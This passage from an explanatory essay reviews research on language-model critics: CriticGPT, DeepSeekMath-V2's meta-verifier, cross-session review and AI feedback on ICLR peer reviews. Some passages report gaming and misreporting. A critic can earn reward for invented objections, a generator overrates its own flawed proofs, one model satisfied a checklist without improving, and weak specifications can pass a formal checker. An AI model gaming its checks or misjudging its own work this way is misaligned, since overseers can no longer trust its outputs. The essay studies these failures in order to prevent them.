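Leaving out what the author hopes to hear may matter more when people submit their own work. The experiment with short stories showed that one line stating the user's view can change many of a model's verdicts, so asking "Is this step valid?" seems safer than asking "I think this step is valid. Do you agree?"

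Song found no clear benefit from showing reviewers the original request for each text, although a critic who doesn't know that an essay is for schoolchildren may object to its lack of technical detail. Withholding the request raised the F1 scores of the two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score. Song didn't test whether these changes could be due to chance, and one of them shrank when failed sessions were counted as zero.

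### Permission to find nothing

People often advise telling a model that it may answer "no serious fault". This is plausible, because asking for "the main weaknesses" implies that there are some, but the evidence for it is indirect. Thakkar's system was free to make no comment, and it classified 2,692 of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback as needing none. This shows that a model will use the option, but not that it chose the right reviews or would have invented problems without the option.

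The permission could also lead Claude Opus 4.8, which already approves most flawed proofs, to miss even more real errors. A fair test would use both sound and flawed texts and count the faults missed as well as the false objections avoided.

### A fresh session and a second model

A model reviewing its own work in the same conversation can see the reasoning that led to its mistakes, which may make those mistakes look justified. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) cites Tsui's research on 14 open models that answer without reasoning first. These models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from someone else.

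Song's results give weaker support for starting a new session. Claude's reviews had an average F1 score of 28.6 in a fresh session, 27.1 in the original conversation and 21.7 when it reviewed the text a second time in that conversation. Only the second-review score differed significantly from the fresh-session score. In the first version of the paper, Song reported that a fresh session was clearly better than a single review in the original conversation, but withdrew that claim after discovering that one set of records might not be genuine model output. A fresh session therefore seems better than a second review in the same conversation, but may be no better than a single one.

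A second model may notice different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). However, GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. On the texts where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. Results also varied widely between runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison includes the best of them.

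Averaging repeated checks reduces the randomness in a model's judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. Averaging 16 checks raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining its scores on three separate criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion.

Another improvement came from averaging a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving an attempt 14 out of 20 and a 40% chance of giving it 15. The likelier score is 14, but the average is 14.4, which can break a tie with another attempt. Averaging over 20 possible scores, instead of recording only the likeliest, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. These gains are useful but small, and they concern choosing between solutions, not writing objections.

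### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Developers can also train a model specifically to criticise. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that helped people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. The model is long out of date, but its training shows the main difficulties.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
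2. They compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, whether it invented bugs or dwelt on trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Because the bugs were inserted, the raters knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic tests. The team suspects this was because raters agreed less often about which critiques were good.

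CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with mistakes made by ChatGPT, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT.

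McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more objections caught more bugs but also contained more false objections. To control this, they had the critic produce 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward + b × number of objections

where b is a bonus that the developers set. Suppose one critique makes two objections and has a reward of 1.0, while another makes five and has a reward of 0.4. With b = 0.1 the shorter critique wins, 1.2 to 0.9. With b = 0.3 the longer one wins, 1.9 to 1.6. This works like an adjustable limit on objections, except that an extra objection has to be good enough to avoid lowering the reward too much. The team could choose how much to favour thoroughness over accuracy, but didn't know which balance would help the people using the critiques most.

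The critic also seemed useful outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. A second contractor rating flawless answers without a critique did so 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. A convincing but false objection could also lower a rating.

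### How DeepSeek trained a critic and a generator together

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to criticise and write mathematical proofs. Experts first scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The critic then had to list each proof's faults and predict its score. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the critic's prediction.

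A critic can earn the full reward without finding the real error. In the earlier argument about primes, line 2 is fatally wrong, but a critic that wrongly objected to line 1 and scored the argument 0 would still get full reward. It could therefore learn to reject flawed proofs for invented reasons.

To close the loophole, experts also rated the critic's explanations, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings by checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with an invented explanation earned little or nothing. The explanations' average quality, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Because the same meta-verifier helped set the reward, the critic may partly have learned to write explanations that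 the meta-verifier rates highly.

The generator needed similar training. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded both parts, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof's score and 0.24 on the self-assessment. A worthless proof rated as perfect earns 0, but earns up to 0.24 if the assessment accurately describes its faults. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the generator does best by finding its mistakes and fixing them.

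For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then judged the final proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. These results are better evidence than the model's own scores, though they don't separate the effect of better criticism from the effect of making so many attempts.

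An author can imitate the meta-verifier by opening a fresh session for each objection, giving the model the paper and the objection, and asking whether the fault exists. Shao and colleagues argue that checking an objection this way is easier than finding faults. But their meta-verifier had special training, and the Qwen model, which didn't, rated philosophical objections far too highly. This method also can't find faults that the first critic missed.

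### New training methods in 2026

Kong and colleagues trained a critic by rewarding it for matching experts' analysis of each proof as well as their verdict. They also had it read each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. On proofs kept out of training, the system scored 82.1 on their version of the F1 measure, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

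Requiring eight approvals catches more errors but can reject more sound proofs. Suppose that on each reading, a critic has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof. If the readings were independent, eight would catch 94% of flawed proofs (1 − 0.7⁸) but accept only 66% of sound ones (0.95⁸). The method therefore needs a critic that rarely makes false objections.

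*ProofVerifier* (2026) trains critics on proofs from varied sources, written by several models using different strategies, which should prepare the critics for more kinds of error. The resulting critic was accurate in the paper's experiments. But the reward still depends only on whether the final verdict is right, which leaves open the loophole that DeepSeek tried to close.

Others have made the explanations easier to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to critics of images. Having the critic draw a box around a fault, combined with a change in how the developers applied the rewards, gave substantially better results than having it explain the fault in words. Quotations can similarly show a checker exactly where to look in a text.

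*LeanPRM* (2026) reduces the need for human labels by using the proof checker Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Critics trained on these labels then read ordinary proofs without Lean, and on four of five benchmarks they did better than critics trained on a large set of human labels. The two training sets contained different kinds of text, so the improvement may have come partly from training on proofs rather than from Lean's accuracy. All the flawed examples were mistakes made by Claude, which may leave the critics unprepared for errors that Claude doesn't make.

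### What happens when people work with a model critic

OpenAI also gave CriticGPT's comments to contractors, who could keep, edit or delete them before adding their own. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. With CriticGPT's help, they wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model did by itself and reported fewer invented or trivial ones. Tao recommends the same division of labour, with a person filtering the model's objections.

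In the largest trial, Thakkar and colleagues used a model to criticise the human reviews at ICLR 2025 rather than the papers. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked in sequence on each selected review. Two wrote comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. Only the reviewer and the organisers saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

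In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama models, which would have wasted the authors' time because the paper already reported results for Llama 2. After the system pointed this out, the reviewer asked instead for results on Llama 3 and a particular dataset, which the paper didn't contain.

Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect on a typical review.

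The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of engagement, but writing them also takes authors more work. The share of papers accepted was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that a model can make human criticism clearer, but not that it helps a conference choose better papers.

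In a smaller study presented at the Peer Review Congress, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski compared reviews by people, models and both together. Their 2024 experiment used 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. They recruited 60 reviewers and 73 people to rate the reviews from 0 to 5.

| Model | Model alone | Model and human |
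|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Human reviews without AI scored 3.3. All three combinations scored higher, but the researchers work for the company that makes Symby. Raters who were told that AI might be involved gave an average of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others, and that difference is larger than the gap between human reviews and those written with Claude. The scores measure how good a review seemed, not how many of its objections were correct.

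### When the critic and the generator make the same mistake

None of these methods helps much with errors that every available critic overlooks. In the main comparison by Song, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors. They would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently of each other. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer to find, but an author can't tell from two favourable reviews whether such an error remains.

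Training a generator on proofs that a critic has approved can make the errors the critic misses more common. Suppose a generator writes 100 proofs, of which 40 are sound, 50 have faults that the critic notices and 10 have a fault that it always misses. If the critic approves the 40 sound proofs and the 10 with the missed fault, that fault appears in 20% of the approved proofs, compared with 10% of the original set. Training on the approved proofs will teach the generator to make that mistake more often. If the faulty proofs are also easier to write than sound ones, further rounds could make the mistake still more common while the critic's approval rate keeps rising. Something similar happened to the small model that learned to satisfy a fixed checklist for stories without writing better ones.

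DeepSeek tried to prevent this by retraining the critic on new proofs from the generator. But in the last two rounds, the labels came entirely from the critic and the meta-verifier. A proof got full marks if repeated analyses found no fault that the meta-verifier confirmed, so any fault that every analysis missed would enter the training data as correct reasoning. The team found that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, which makes this less worrying, but rare or subtle errors could still get through.

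An exact checker such as Lean removes much of this risk, but a generator can still pass the check by proving the wrong thing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models may write weak or empty specifications (formal statements of what a program should do). For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the checker will correctly certify it. To catch the mistake, someone has to notice that the specification never requires the program to return the numbers it was given.
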